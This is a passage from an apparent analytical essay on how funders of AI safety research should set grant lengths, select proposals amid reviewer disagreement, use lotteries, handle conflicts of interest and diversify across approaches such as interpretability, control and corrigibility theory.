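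Ending projects early also lets a funder try more of them. Suppose the example funder has $20 million and each team costs $1 million a year. It can fund four teams for five years, or fund 12 teams for one year and then continue two of them for four more. If each team has a 10 percent chance of having a good approach, the four long grants include 0.4 good approaches on average. To match that, each of the two surviving teams must have a 20 percent chance, so the first-year review has to pick teams that are twice as likely as average to have a good approach. That is plausible for battery research but much harder for a theory that might look confused for years before it works.

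Nintil describes a 2015 model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues that supports this approach of starting many small projects and ending many of them early. Nintil also raises the good objection that the model assumes a fixed set of projects waiting for money, when researchers choose what to propose. If they expect a funder to drop ten of every 12 teams after a year, those with slow ideas will propose something quicker or apply elsewhere. The reviews would then seem to work well, because every remaining team would have chosen a problem that shows progress within a year.

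ARPA-E's experience can't settle how often a funder should stop projects. Its directors presumably end the least promising ones, so we can learn little about what those projects would have achieved with more time by comparing them with the survivors. Its teams also work on technologies with measurable performance, such as the energy a battery stores per kilogram. Some AI safety work has similar targets. A team building a verification tool could agree to prove a stated property for a model of a given size by a given date, and the funder could stop the project if the team was far from doing so. Writing a fair first-year milestone for a project to define corrigibility would be much harder.

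### Grants to individuals and organisations in AI safety

AI safety organisations often get multi-year grants, while individuals get a few months' pay. Manifund reports that Coefficient Giving gave Redwood Research more than $70 million over two years and the training organisation BlueDot Impact $25.6 million in general support over three years. BlueDot had made 1,276 grants by November 2026, mostly to people and new projects, averaging about $7,200. Its larger grants for starting new projects run for only six to 12 months.

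The Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August 2026, was for years one of the main places where individuals could apply for funding. Through 2024 it made 100 to 200 grants a year, averaging about $25,000 to $60,000 each. At roughly $100,000 per person-year, an average grant paid for three to seven months of work. So although the fund often supported individuals, it did not offer the security that HHMI does, and a researcher with six months of funding and no assurance of more would be unwise to begin a five-year problem.

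The fund's outgoing managers partly blamed its closure on institutional friction over grants to individuals, for-profit companies and work close to policy, according to Manifund. This friction was administrative, so it is weak evidence about the quality of the grants. Paying hundreds of individuals takes a lot of checking and paperwork per dollar, which makes the grants unattractive to a large institution even when the research is worth funding.

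Several of the managers plan to continue making grants part-time through Lightcone Commons and another fund. A successor, the Transformative AI Fund, started with about $0.9 million of the old fund's money but had not published any grants as of November 1, 2026. The old fund set aside about $2.8 million for existing applicants and other projects, most of it to go through Lightcone Commons, which was due to make its recommendations in late October. Someone who applied in the spring could have waited for months without knowing whether they would be funded. The NIH evidence suggests that some people in that position would take other jobs, especially if they had no second funder.

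Jan Beckers's GTR AI Safety Fund, which prefers to fund people, could fill part of this gap. Manifund reports that the fund's grants range from covering initial research costs to supporting several years of building an organisation, and that applicants should receive a decision or an invitation to a call within 21 days. Whether the grants encourage exploration depends on how long each one lasts and what the fund does after a disappointing first year, because a funder can tolerate as little failure from a person as from a project.

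Funders of individuals have done more to forgive early failure than to reward late success. One exception is the small fund for corrigibility research, which had paid $75,000 in prizes for existing work by the end of September 2026. Prizes give researchers a reason to finish something important, and the funder doesn't have to predict who will. But the lemonade sellers only had to wait a few minutes for their reward, and a theorist can't live for three years on the chance of a prize. The closest equivalent to the sellers' pay scheme would be a secure salary with a large prize at the end.

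A multi-year grant to an organisation can give researchers job security while still letting projects end early. If Resolution gives up on an approach, it can move the staff to another one without anybody losing a salary. This resembles the NIH laboratories with several grants, where a delay to one grant did no measurable harm to anyone's career. But the organisation's leaders then decide how much failure to tolerate, and a three-year grant does little for exploration if they expect every employee to publish something every six months.

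### Who should get which grant

Grants to people suit theorists who have already shown that they choose good problems. The example funder could offer such a person $400,000 a year for five years, with a lenient review after the third year and a year of wind-down money if the funder decides not to renew. The wind-down money would make exploration safer for the researcher. If the funder declined to renew 30 percent of these grants, it would add an average of only $120,000, or 6 percent, to the cost of each $2 million grant.

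A five-year grant would be a poor choice for most newcomers, because the funder has little idea which of them would use the freedom well. It could instead give 20 of them $100,000 each for a year of work they have proposed, then offer five-year grants to the best four. The first year would cost $2 million, the same as one five-year grant. The funder should judge that year by how clearly each person thinks and how they respond when an idea fails, because demanding results would push all 20 towards known methods.

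Tenured professors already have job security from their universities, so the funder can simply offer them a longer grant. Their students and postdocs don't have that security, and they suffer most when money is late. A three-year grant to a professor could include a separate promise to pay each postdoc for a fourth year. That promise would also help the professor recruit people into a field where the funding may not last.

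Project grants are best when the funder knows what it wants and can tell whether it has received it, as with a verification tool, a dataset of model failures or a computer-checked version of an important proof. The people doing this work may be just as talented as those who receive person grants, but they need less freedom, and agreed outputs protect the funder if the team loses interest. A theorist with a person grant might also need a project grant to pay an engineer to test the theory on real models.

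How soon advanced AI arrives also affects how much failure a funder should tolerate. Suppose a success only counts if it comes before advanced AI does, and the chance of arrival is the same each year. If the median arrival time is 5 years, exploring in the three-year example still yields slightly more useful successes than the known method (1.43 versus 1.37). With a median of 2 years the two are about equal, and with 1 year the known method is better. When advanced AI is expected very soon, a researcher has too little time to benefit from a discovery or recover from a failure.

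Faster research has the opposite effect. If AI tools let the theorist test a new method in six months instead of a year, a three-year grant would allow six attempts. If the known method still succeeded in 60 percent of attempts, exploring would break even when the new method had a 20 percent chance of working, down from 33 percent. A funder could then support ideas that are less likely to work without lengthening its grants, as long as a theorist who reports a failure after six months still has a salary for the next attempt.

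## Selecting proposals when experts disagree

Suppose three experts review the corrigibility team's proposal. One scores it 10 out of 10, and the other two give it a 4. The example funder could reject it because the average is only 6, fund it because one expert loves it, let a staff member decide, or draw lots. The right choice depends on how well review scores predict the results of proposed research.

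### How well scores predict results

In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared review scores with later results for 137,215 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. They compared grants scored by the same panel in the same year and adjusted for each applicant's publications, earlier grants, career stage and university. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 percent fewer citations, 7 percent fewer papers, 14 percent fewer patents and 22 percent fewer papers in the top 0.1 percent by citations. So the panels knew something the funder couldn't have learned from a CV, and their scores were most informative about rare successes.

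In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the NIH review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications, and found no agreement between reviewers about which applications were better. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, each reviewer was consistent, but different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses.

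Discussion among reviewers didn't resolve the disagreement between panels. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Discussion raised agreement within a panel from 0.08 to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05 afterward, slightly below chance. The members of each panel had persuaded one another, and a different panel would have settled on different scores.

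Both findings can be true. All of Pier's applications were good enough to win funding eventually, and reviewers may be able to tell good proposals from bad ones but not rank the good ones. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee showed this in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*, using 72 biomedical applications that each had three reviewers. Agreement was around 0.4 across all 72, but low, and sometimes zero, among the best.

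That can't be the whole explanation, because Li and Agha also studied only funded grants. Their sample of 137,215 grants was large enough to reveal a very weak link. The average grant led to 291 citations, so a 15 percent drop is about 43 citations, compared with a standard deviation of 574. A difference that small is clear across the whole sample but hardly helps anyone choose between two grants. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants with the best scores and found that the scores poorly distinguished productive grants from unproductive ones.

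Li and Agha also used the average score of a whole panel, which is much less noisy than one person's opinion. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the applications rather than from the reviewers or chance. If one review has reliability r, then

reliability of the average of k reviews = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

If r is 0.25, three reviewers give a reliability of 0.5 and nine give 0.75, a common standard for "good". In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) studied 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found that r ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. At those values, the funders would have needed 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75.

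A reliability of 0.5 means that the funder should halve the gap between a proposal's score and the typical score. If a proposal's three reviewers score it 2 points above the typical proposal, a much larger group would probably score it about 1 point above.

Hiring better reviewers may not reduce disagreement much. Hesselberg and colleagues traced only 3 percent of the variation in disagreement to reviewers' stable habits, such as harshness, and found that specialists disagreed about 15 percent more than general panel members did. Specialists in AI safety may also disagree more than generalists, since they belong to rival schools of thought about what would make AI safe.

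### Whether review punishes novelty and risk

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. The researchers randomly assigned 15 of 150 short proposals to each of 142 evaluators, who didn't know who had written them. Evaluators whose own research was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower, on a ten-point scale, than those whose research was furthest away, probably because experts notice more problems. So if the example funder sends the corrigibility proposal to corrigibility theorists and the proposal for a verification tool to generalists, the tool may start with an advantage of up to one point.

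The most novel fifth of proposals, judged by how many new combinations of subject keywords they contained, also got lower scores. Among less novel proposals, slightly more novel ones scored higher. This evidence is weaker, because nobody can assign novelty to a proposal at random. The penalty was clear after the researchers adjusted for factors such as the topic and the applicant's publications, but before that it was small enough to be chance. They also couldn't rule out that very novel proposals are worse on average.

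*Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) looks at risk instead. It covers 103,164 NIH grant periods from 1980 to 2015, measures each project's risk by the papers it had produced, and checks whether the NIH renewed the grant. The table compares the riskiest and safest tenths on each of the four risk measures.

| Sign of risk | Fall in renewal rate | Relative fall |
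|---|---|---|
| Large gap between the best- and worst-cited papers | 9.5 points | 20.5% |
| A paper that later work cites without citing its sources | 11.1 points | 24.4% |
| Topics new to the investigator | 6.9 points | 15.2% |
| Topics that similar grantees weren't studying | 4.0 points | 9.5% |

Novel research, by contrast, was more likely to win renewal. Novel research isn't necessarily risky. For example, the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers was novel, but its proponents could test it fairly directly.

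Among renewed grants, patents cited the riskier ones more often, which suggests that panels held risky projects to a higher standard, though they may be right to turn down some risky work. The penalty for risk was also larger in novel fields, where a funder can learn the most from trying something. But Azoulay and Greenblatt couldn't see who had applied for renewal, so some of the risk takers may have moved on to other work rather than been rejected.

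A single overall score makes it easy for reviewers to penalise risk without meaning to. The corrigibility programme has a 2 percent chance of success, and a reviewer could reasonably give it a 4 for that reason alone. The example funder should ask reviewers for two numbers, the chance of success and the value of success, and multiply them itself.

### Three proposals and three reviewers

The choice of procedure can matter as much as the scores. Here the same three reviewers have scored three proposals.

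| Proposal | Scores | Average | Highest | Average without the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification tool | 7, 7, 7 | 7.0 | 7 | 7.0 |
| Interpretability study | 8, 8, 3 | 6.3 | 8 | 8.0 |
| Corrigibility theory | 10, 4, 4 | 6.0 | 10 | 7.0 |

A funder that can afford only one proposal would choose the verification tool if it averages the scores, the corrigibility theory if it lets a single champion decide, and the interpretability study if it ignores each proposal's worst score. A lottery among proposals that average at least 6 would give each a one-in-three chance.

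Whether the funder should side with the champion depends on why the reviewers disagree. Suppose each extra point doubles the value of the research, so a 4 means 16 units of value, a 7 means 128 and a 10 means 1,024. If all three reviewers see the same merits and their scores differ only by random error, the best guess for the theory is its average score of 6, or 64 units, which is half the value of the tool. But if only one reviewer understands the theory and the funder can't tell which, the theory's expected value is (1,024 + 16 + 16) ÷ 3, or 352 units, almost three times that of the tool.

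Relying on a champion also gets riskier as the number of reviewers grows. If each reviewer has a 10 percent chance of loving a mediocre proposal, there is a 27 percent chance that at least one of three reviewers will champion it, and a 65 percent chance with ten. Funders that use champions therefore usually limit how many proposals each champion can approve.

| Procedure | What it rewards | How it fails |
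|---|---|---|
| Averaging scores | Proposals that nobody dislikes | One hostile review can sink a bold idea |
| One enthusiast | Proposals that somebody badly wants to fund | It funds that person's mistakes and friends |
| A manager's discretion | Proposals that fit the manager's plan | One person's blind spots shape the whole programme |
| Lottery above a bar | Proposals that are good enough | A weak proposal can beat a much better one |

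### Evidence on averages, champions and managers

Since 2017 the Danish foundation Villum Fonden has given each reviewer in one of its programmes a vote that guarantees funding for one proposal. The US National Science Foundation has proposed trials of the same idea, often called a golden ticket. The published study of Villum's programme relies on interviews and surveys about how risky the grantees thought their work was, so it can't show whether the reviewers chose well.

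Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, indirectly tested whether funders should back proposals that one reviewer strongly favours, using 10,625 papers that a leading AI conference rejected between 2017 and 2024. Wang compared ways of choosing the extra papers if the conference had accepted 10 percent more each year. Papers with the best average scores later ranked 7.75 percentile points higher for citations than papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer, which did about as well as papers drawn at random.

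This is the evidence closest to AI safety, and it counts against golden tickets. But the reviewers were scoring finished papers and could give as many high scores as they liked. Someone with only one ticket might choose more carefully. Wang also compared average citation percentiles, on which the most important paper of the decade ranks barely higher than any other paper in the top 1 percent. That difference matters a lot to a funder that expects one success to make up for 50 failures.

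Wang reports that an earlier study, *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?*, found no link between disagreement and citations among 227 biomedical grants. However, 1,836 other applications in the same competitions won no money, and they probably included most of the proposals that only one reviewer strongly favored.

The evidence on discretion is a little more encouraging. At ARPA-E, programme directors read the reviews but make their own choices. According to Wang's summary of research by Goldstein and Kearney, the directors tended to pick proposals that reviewers disagreed about or called creative, with no significant loss in short-term performance. Li and Agha found something similar at the NIH, where about 1 percent of the grants in their sample were funded despite very poor scores and did better than those scores predicted. But NIH staff made such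 exceptions rarely, presumably when they had a strong reason, and they might do worse if they chose every grant that way.

### Evidence on lotteries

Drawing lots makes most sense near the funding cut-off, where luck already largely decides who wins. Wang describes an Australian study that simulated different selections of reviewers for 2,705 applications. Of the 620 that had won funding, 59 percent would sometimes have lost with other reviewers, and only 9 percent of all the applications won in every simulation. When extra government money let an NIH institute fund 165 grants that had missed its cut-off, those grants earned about as many citations per dollar as 458 that had made it.

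Most funders that use lotteries set a quality bar and draw at random from the proposals above it. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that a proposal can then lose to a clearly worse one. Other funders accept the best proposals outright, reject the worst and draw lots for the rest, but a tiny change in one score can still move a proposal from no chance of funding to an even chance. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) suggests making each proposal's chance rise gradually with its score.

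Trials have shown more about who applies and what lotteries cost than about the research they produce:

- **Britain.** The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) describes a lottery for small humanities and social science grants. Applications rose from about 600 to over 1,100 a round, and about 60 percent passed the quality bar. The share of awards going to researchers of Asian heritage rose from 11 to 17 percent. The academy extended the trial to 2028, partly because it didn't yet know how the research had turned out.
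- **Germany.** One funder held the lottery first and reviewed only the applications it drew. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* estimates that this cut the total economic cost of choosing by 68 percent compared with ordinary review. The number of funded projects from women rose by 23 percent compared with the funder's previous procedure.
- **New Zealand.** Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, followed 88 researchers who had won or lost a lottery after passing an initial review. Over about four years, the winners published 0.95 times as many papers as the losers and had 1.06 times as many citations. The sample was so small that the true effect on papers could be anything from a fall of a third to a rise of nearly 40 percent.

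A lottery also gives the funder a fair comparison group. Most funders can't tell whether their grantees succeeded because of the money or would have succeeded anyway, but a funder that draws lots can compare winners with losers. This works for common outcomes, such as whether people stay in AI safety, but the funder would need thousands of grantees to measure the effect on breakthroughs that happen 2 percent of the time.

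Lotteries work well for small grants to newcomers, where many applicants are similar and careful review is expensive relative to the grant. They are a poor way to award large theory grants. If only two of 60 teams can develop a useful theory of corrigibility, a funder that picks 30 at random has about a one in four chance of missing both.

### How AI safety funders decide

Coefficient Giving relies on staff discretion. A grant needs only one approval beyond the investigator's. The organization has also moved decisions closer to the staff who know most about each grant and dropped steps that slowed proposals clearly above its funding bar. These changes help explain how it approved $10 million in 12 days for Tsimerman's institute, which aims to draw top mathematicians into AI safety.

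The Survival and Flourishing Fund combines champions with the S-process, in which several evaluators draw value curves for the applicants. According to Manifund, about 40 "Speculators" each have $400,000 to $500,000 to give away on their own judgment between rounds. Their combined budget has grown from $4 million to about $20 million. A Speculator's grant also guarantees the applicant entry to the next main round, and over 95 percent of the applications that evaluators considered in past rounds had received such a grant. A single Speculator can therefore get a project considered, and the evaluators then decide whether it gets much more money.

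Lightcone Commons has a similar arrangement. Its "direct grantors" can pay a project immediately, and the next round repays them out of the first money it allocates to that project. Grantors who want their money back therefore have a reason to choose projects that other evaluators will like, which could make these grants less adventurous than they look.

### Speed and error

Quick decisions help researchers start sooner but leave less time to find problems. Suppose a $10 million grant has an 80 percent chance of producing $30 million of value and a 20 percent chance of producing nothing. If the funder approves it immediately, the expected gain is 0.8 × 30 − 10, or $14 million.

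A second reviewer might take two months, catch half of the bad grants and wrongly reject 10 percent of the good ones. If the median arrival of advanced AI is five years away, the two-month delay reduces the value by about 2.3 percent. The expected gain falls to about $12.9 million, mainly because the reviewer rejects some good grants and much less because of the delay.

The second review becomes worthwhile if bad grants do harm. If each bad grant causes $30 million of damage instead of producing nothing, immediate approval gains $8 million and the second review raises that to about $10 million. So a funder can approve grants quickly when the worst likely outcome is wasted money, but it should take longer to review research that might help companies build more dangerous systems. Tsimerman's institute seems a reasonable candidate for fast approval, especially since its $10 million is only an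 initial grant.

Funders can misjudge a recipient as well as the research, and they may not be able to undo the mistake. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommendation because of the recipient's public statements, but a Speculator's grant to the same person had already gone out. The fund's operating company also admitted to confusion, delays and a backlash from evaluators in the slower main process. It now asks a panel of nine outside organisations for non-binding opinions on disputed grants.

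### Conflicts of interest

In a small field, the people who know an applicant's work best are often friends, former colleagues or rivals. Boudreau and colleagues found no sign that evaluators adjusted their scores to benefit their own careers, but those evaluators didn't know whose proposals they were reading, whereas a Speculator usually does. Keeping applicants anonymous would be hard in AI safety, since perhaps a dozen people could have written a given proposal on corrigibility.

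Conflicts of interest can also come from money. Lightcone Commons charges a fee of up to 5 percent on top of grants, of which 2 percentage points go to the evaluators. On a $45 million round, the full rate would pay them $900,000, so they earn more when funders give more. Coefficient Giving has tried to remove one financial conflict, though its approach doesn't address conflicts that come from friendships. Manifund reports that when Coefficient Giving invests in for-profit AI companies, it donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, so that its policy grants can't raise the value of its own holdings.

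A second approval protects against conflicts of interest only if the second reviewer is independent. If two reviewers each miss 30 percent of bad grants, they will both miss 9 percent of them when their mistakes are unrelated, but up to 30 percent when they share friends and assumptions. Approval from a second funder has the same weakness. Zvi Mowshowitz and Scott Alexander have both evaluated for the Survival and Flourishing Fund and are now evaluators for Lightcone Commons, so a team that wins money from both funders may have convinced the same people twice.

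The example funder could let people with a connection to the applicant write reviews, as long as they disclose the connection and someone else makes the approval decision. Banning them would remove most of the people who can judge the work. For the corrigibility proposal, the approver might be a mathematician from outside AI safety, who could ask the reviewer who gave it a 10 to explain what the other two had missed.

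## Spreading the money across approaches

Suppose the mathematician approves the corrigibility proposal, and then nine more that use the same mathematical model of an agent. Each could be a good bet on its own, but if that model is wrong, all ten will fail. So the example funder has to consider what its grants have in common as well as how good each one is.

### Parallel paths

In 1961, the economist Richard Nelson made the classic case for trying several approaches at once, after studying Air Force research at the RAND Corporation. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) goes through Nelson's example of a new fighter aircraft. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. There is a 40 percent chance that the design is good and needs another $50 million and 20 months, and a 60 percent chance that it is poor and needs another $100 million and 50 months.

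| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time | Total if each month costs $1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90M | 58 months | $148M |
| Two at once | $88M | 51 months | $139M |
| Three at once | $91M | 46 months | $137M |
| Up to three, one after another | $80M | 66 months | $146M |

Two prototypes cost less in total than one because they cut the chance of having to finish a poor design from 60 to 36 percent. If each month is worth $1 million, building three at once is the best plan. Scherer added the last row, which Nelson had left out. Building one prototype at a time is the cheapest plan, and it is the best of the four if a month is worth less than about $500,000.

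Nelson (1959) concluded in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* that parallel projects make the most sense when the advance is large, nobody knows which design is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system. Speculative AI safety research fits this description fairly well. A few years of theory cost a few million dollars, far less than training a leading AI model.

Experts can also be badly wrong about which approach to favour. In December 1941, American officials thought centrifuges were one of the two best ways to make material for an atomic bomb. Less than a year later they cancelled the centrifuge plant. The project could continue despite this mistake because they had backed five methods, four of which they took into production.

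Scherer also examined funding projects in waves, with each new wave starting only if the last one failed. In one case, each project had a 1 percent chance of success, and a success was worth 25 times a project's cost every year. The best single wave had 108 projects and a 66 percent chance of success. The best two-wave plan had an 83 percent chance and used up to 174 projects, but only about 123 on average. Adding a third or fourth wave made little difference to profits. The example funder could copy this plan only if it could recognise a failed first wave within a few years.

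### Shared assumptions

If n programmes are independent and each has a probability p of success, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With a 5 percent chance each, ten programmes have a 40 percent chance of at least one success, and thirty have 79 percent.

Now suppose there is a 50 percent chance that all the programmes fail together, perhaps because advanced AI turns out to work very differently from the systems they studied. Otherwise, each has an independent 10 percent chance of success. A single programme still has a 5 percent chance overall, but the chance of at least one success is now 33 percent with ten programmes and only 48 percent with thirty. It can't exceed 50 percent, however many programmes are funded.

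The table shows what happens when the funder divides the programmes equally between assumptions that each have an independent 50 percent chance of being right.

| Assumptions behind the programmes | Ten programmes | Thirty programmes |
|---|---|---|
| One, shared by all | 33% | 48% |
| Two | 37% | 64% |
| Five | 39% | 74% |
| Programmes fully independent | 40% | 79% |

Sharing an assumption barely reduces the chance that at least one programme succeeds if a funder has ten programmes, but reduces it a lot if the funder has thirty. Sixteen programmes split between two assumptions have a 49 percent chance of at least one success, slightly better than thirty programmes that all rely on the same assumption.

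A large funder should therefore be willing to back assumptions it finds less plausible. Suppose it already has 20 programmes based on one assumption, which give it a 44 percent chance of at least one success. Ten more based on the same assumption would add 4 percentage points. Ten based on a second assumption, with only a 20 percent chance of being right, would add 7. The second assumption would be the better choice if its chance of being right was above 11 percent. Reviewers who mark down risky or unfamiliar work could easily reject all ten of the programmes based on the second assumption.

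Spreading the money doesn't change the expected number of successes, which is 1.5 for thirty programmes in every row of the table. It helps because the first success is worth more than the second. But spreading makes success less likely when a safety method needs two successes to work at all, such as a definition of corrigibility and a way to train it into a model. Two independent programmes with a 5 percent chance each have a 0.25 percent chance of both succeeding, which rises to 0.5 percent if they share the assumption that has a 50 percent chance of being true. A funder should therefore want the parts of a single method to rest on the same assumption, even though rival methods should rest on different ones.

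Nearly all alignment research shares some assumptions. In an August 2026 debate, transcribed in *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, said he expects aligning superintelligence to be roughly beyond current human institutions. Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, strongly disagreed. If Yudkowsky is right, every alignment programme in the portfolio could fail, however varied their methods, and the funder would need to have backed something else, such as efforts to slow AI development.

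### Why a large portfolio may not average out

Successes also differ enormously in value. Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, found that the top 10 percent of innovations accounted for 48 to 93 percent of total returns, depending on the sample. They concluded that nobody should condemn a technology programme for having many failures, and that a funder often needs a sizeable number of projects to be reasonably confident of a notable success. But they found that returns are so uneven that even a large portfolio remains risky.

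In a 2011 paper, Scherer simulated drawing 100 payoffs at random from a very uneven distribution and repeated this 40 times. The average payoff was $7,032, so the total for a set of 100 averaged about $703,000. The largest payoff in each set averaged about $335,000, nearly half of that total, but it ranged from $58,000 to over $1 million.

The formula Scherer used has an expected value of about $14,200. Even with 4,000 draws, the average was half that, because much of the expected value comes from huge payoffs that are too rare to have turned up.

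If the value of safety research is this uneven, two equally good funders could each make 100 grants of $5 million and end up with very different records. But the evidence of unevenness comes from commercial returns, and nobody knows how uneven the returns to safety research are. They could be more uneven, since most theories of corrigibility would be worth nothing and one might be worth a great deal.

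### How many vaccines to back

In 2020, governments had to decide which Covid vaccine factories to pay for before anyone knew which vaccines would work. Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021), in *Preparing for a Pandemic*, modelled how many candidates a country should back. Their *Online Appendix Preparing for a Pandemic* (2021) breaks each candidate's chance of success into four parts, with these values as of August 2020:

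- There was a 90 percent chance that any Covid vaccine was feasible.
- The chance that a general technology would work was 80 percent for established types, 60 percent for RNA vaccines and 40 percent for DNA vaccines.
- Each variety of a technology had an 80 percent chance of working.
- The individual candidate had a 50 percent chance if it was in the last phase of trials, falling to 14 percent if it hadn't reached human trials.

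An RNA vaccine in the last phase had a 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 22 percent chance of success. Every candidate shared the 0.9 factor and every RNA vaccine shared the 0.6 factor, so in the model similar vaccines were likely to fail together.

The best portfolio had 27 candidates for the United States and 12 for Chile, which had less GDP to protect. Returns diminished quickly as spending rose, so half the ideal budget would have given the world about 80 percent of the benefit ($109 per person instead of $137). Doubling the price of factory capacity cut the best American portfolio from 27 candidates to 18.

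Ahuja and colleagues also tested a stronger correlation between vaccines of the same variety, and the best American portfolio grew to 30 candidates. That result is weaker evidence for diversifying than it seems. They meant to keep each candidate's overall chance the same, but the adjustment they describe would raise the combined chance for the last two parts from 11 to 34 percent for a candidate that hadn't reached human trials. The portfolio may have grown simply because the adjustment made candidates look more likely to work.

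Several vaccines succeeded, including the RNA ones. The authors admit that this may have been luck, or that they may have misjudged the vaccines' odds of success or the correlation between them. They still estimate that if governments had built as much capacity as the model recommended, the world would have finished vaccinating in October 2021 instead of June 2022, and gained $1.14 trillion.

The example funder can use the same layers, although it has no past trials from which to estimate the numbers. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that any alignment theory can be ready and useful in time, a 40 percent chance that a given approach is sound, and a 25 percent chance that a given team succeeds if its approach is sound. Each team then has a 5 percent chance of success. Ten teams using one approach have a 19 percent chance of at least one success. Spreading them over two approaches raises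 the chance to 26 percent, over five to 31 percent, and over ten to only 33 percent. So the funder gets most of the benefit of spreading by funding five approaches with two teams each, and the two teams on each approach can check each other's work.

### Where the research is now

About 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, roughly twice as many as in 2022, and another 500 or so worked on policy and other non-technical subjects. They are hard to divide by approach, because many work on several and because papers and grants indicate different priorities.

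The number of papers using interpretability's core terms rose from about 70 in 2021 to more than 650 in 2025. Yet itemised public grants for interpretability come to only about $1 million, presumably because AI companies and general grants to organisations pay for most of the work. Testing models for dangerous abilities has received nearly $100 million in itemised grants, almost all of it in 2024 and 2025 and much of it from governments. Training from human feedback has the most papers, almost 1,800 in 2025, and companies already have commercial reasons to pay for it.

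The table lists some of the main approaches with an assumption that each depends on.

| Approach | What has to be true | State of the field |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Dangerous behaviour appears during tests | Crowded |
| Interpretability | People can understand enough of what a model computes | Crowded |
| Control and monitoring | Overseers can catch a capable model that misbehaves | Growing quickly |
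| Theory of how models learn | Theorems describe real training closely enough | Thin until 2026 |
| Theory of agents, including corrigibility | Idealised agents resemble real AI systems | Thin |
| Game theory and economics | Rules and incentives can shape what AI systems do | Thin |

Research on the theory of agents has shrunk as a share of AI safety research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which pioneered it, moved from technical research to communications and policy in 2024. Resolution believes that safety research inside AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental. Resolution raises money for theory, so it has an interest in saying this, but the numbers of papers and grants support its claim.

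An approach with few researchers isn't necessarily a good one to fund, because people may have left it for good reasons. The example funder should ask former researchers why they stopped. The approach is less promising if they left because theorems about idealised agents never applied to real models, but it may be good value if they left because nobody would pay them.

### One large organisation or 60 small projects

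Two funders took nearly opposite approaches in 2026. Coefficient Giving made its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, to Resolution. The UK-led Alignment Project chose the first 60 projects to support from a £27 million fund (about $36 million).

Resolution plans to spread its own work across several areas, including the theory of how models learn, game theory, and scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves). It doesn't know of any approach that is very likely to succeed alone, but thinks that partial successes can fill each other's gaps. For example, game theory might show that two AIs debating in front of a judge would do best by being honest, and learning theory could then show whether training would lead them to behave that way. If separate organisations swap ideas only every six months and superintelligence is a few years away, they will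 have few chances to make such connections.

A large organisation can also spread fixed costs over more researchers. Suppose a team needs $5 million a year of security and engineering before an AI company will let it use an unreleased model. That is about $83,000 per researcher for one organisation with 60 researchers, but about $833,000 for each of ten organisations with six. Below some minimum scale, a team can't do this kind of work at all, so giving it a small grant would achieve nothing.

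The case for the Alignment Project rests on the variety of its grantees. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the projects come from fields including mathematics, economics and cognitive science. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules and incentives could control AI systems. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit LawZero is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. OpenAI said it contributed partly because it sees value in "uncorrelated work".

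Small grants are enough for many of these researchers because universities already pay their salaries. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four Canadian projects that each receive $165,000 for a year, with a possible second year. One will estimate the chances of failures too rare for ordinary testing to find, which requires a good statistician much more than a secure data centre.

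If the whole £27 million went to the first 60 projects, the average would be £450,000, and Resolution's grant would pay for about 265 projects of that size. Suppose Resolution has a 60 percent chance of becoming an effective organisation and would then pursue five independent bets, each with a 15 percent chance of success. Its chance of at least one success would be 33 percent. The 265 small projects would have the same chance of at least one success if each had an independent 1-in-650 chance.

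There may not be 265 good projects to fund, since the Alignment Project shortlisted only 101 proposals. With only 60 good projects, each would need about a 1 in 150 chance of success. Together they would still cost less than a quarter as much as Resolution. The main argument for Resolution is that the important work may need more than £450,000 to get started, in which case funding many smaller projects would not help.

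Resolution's projects may also be more alike than its list of research areas suggests. Scherer warns that a single organisation running several projects may favour certain broad approaches, which makes the projects overlap. Resolution plans to give each research director substantial freedom over topics and hiring, but all of them will report to Irving. Resolution admits that it is also concerned about a drift towards uniformity.

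The two programmes aren't fully independent, either. Three of Resolution's founders, including Irving, came from the UK AI Security Institute, whose alignment team ran the Alignment Project. Outside experts also reviewed the 60 projects, but both programmes rely on the judgment of some of the same people. Resolution will use a small part of its grant to fund outside researchers, which will spread the money more widely but give the same people's judgment even more influence.

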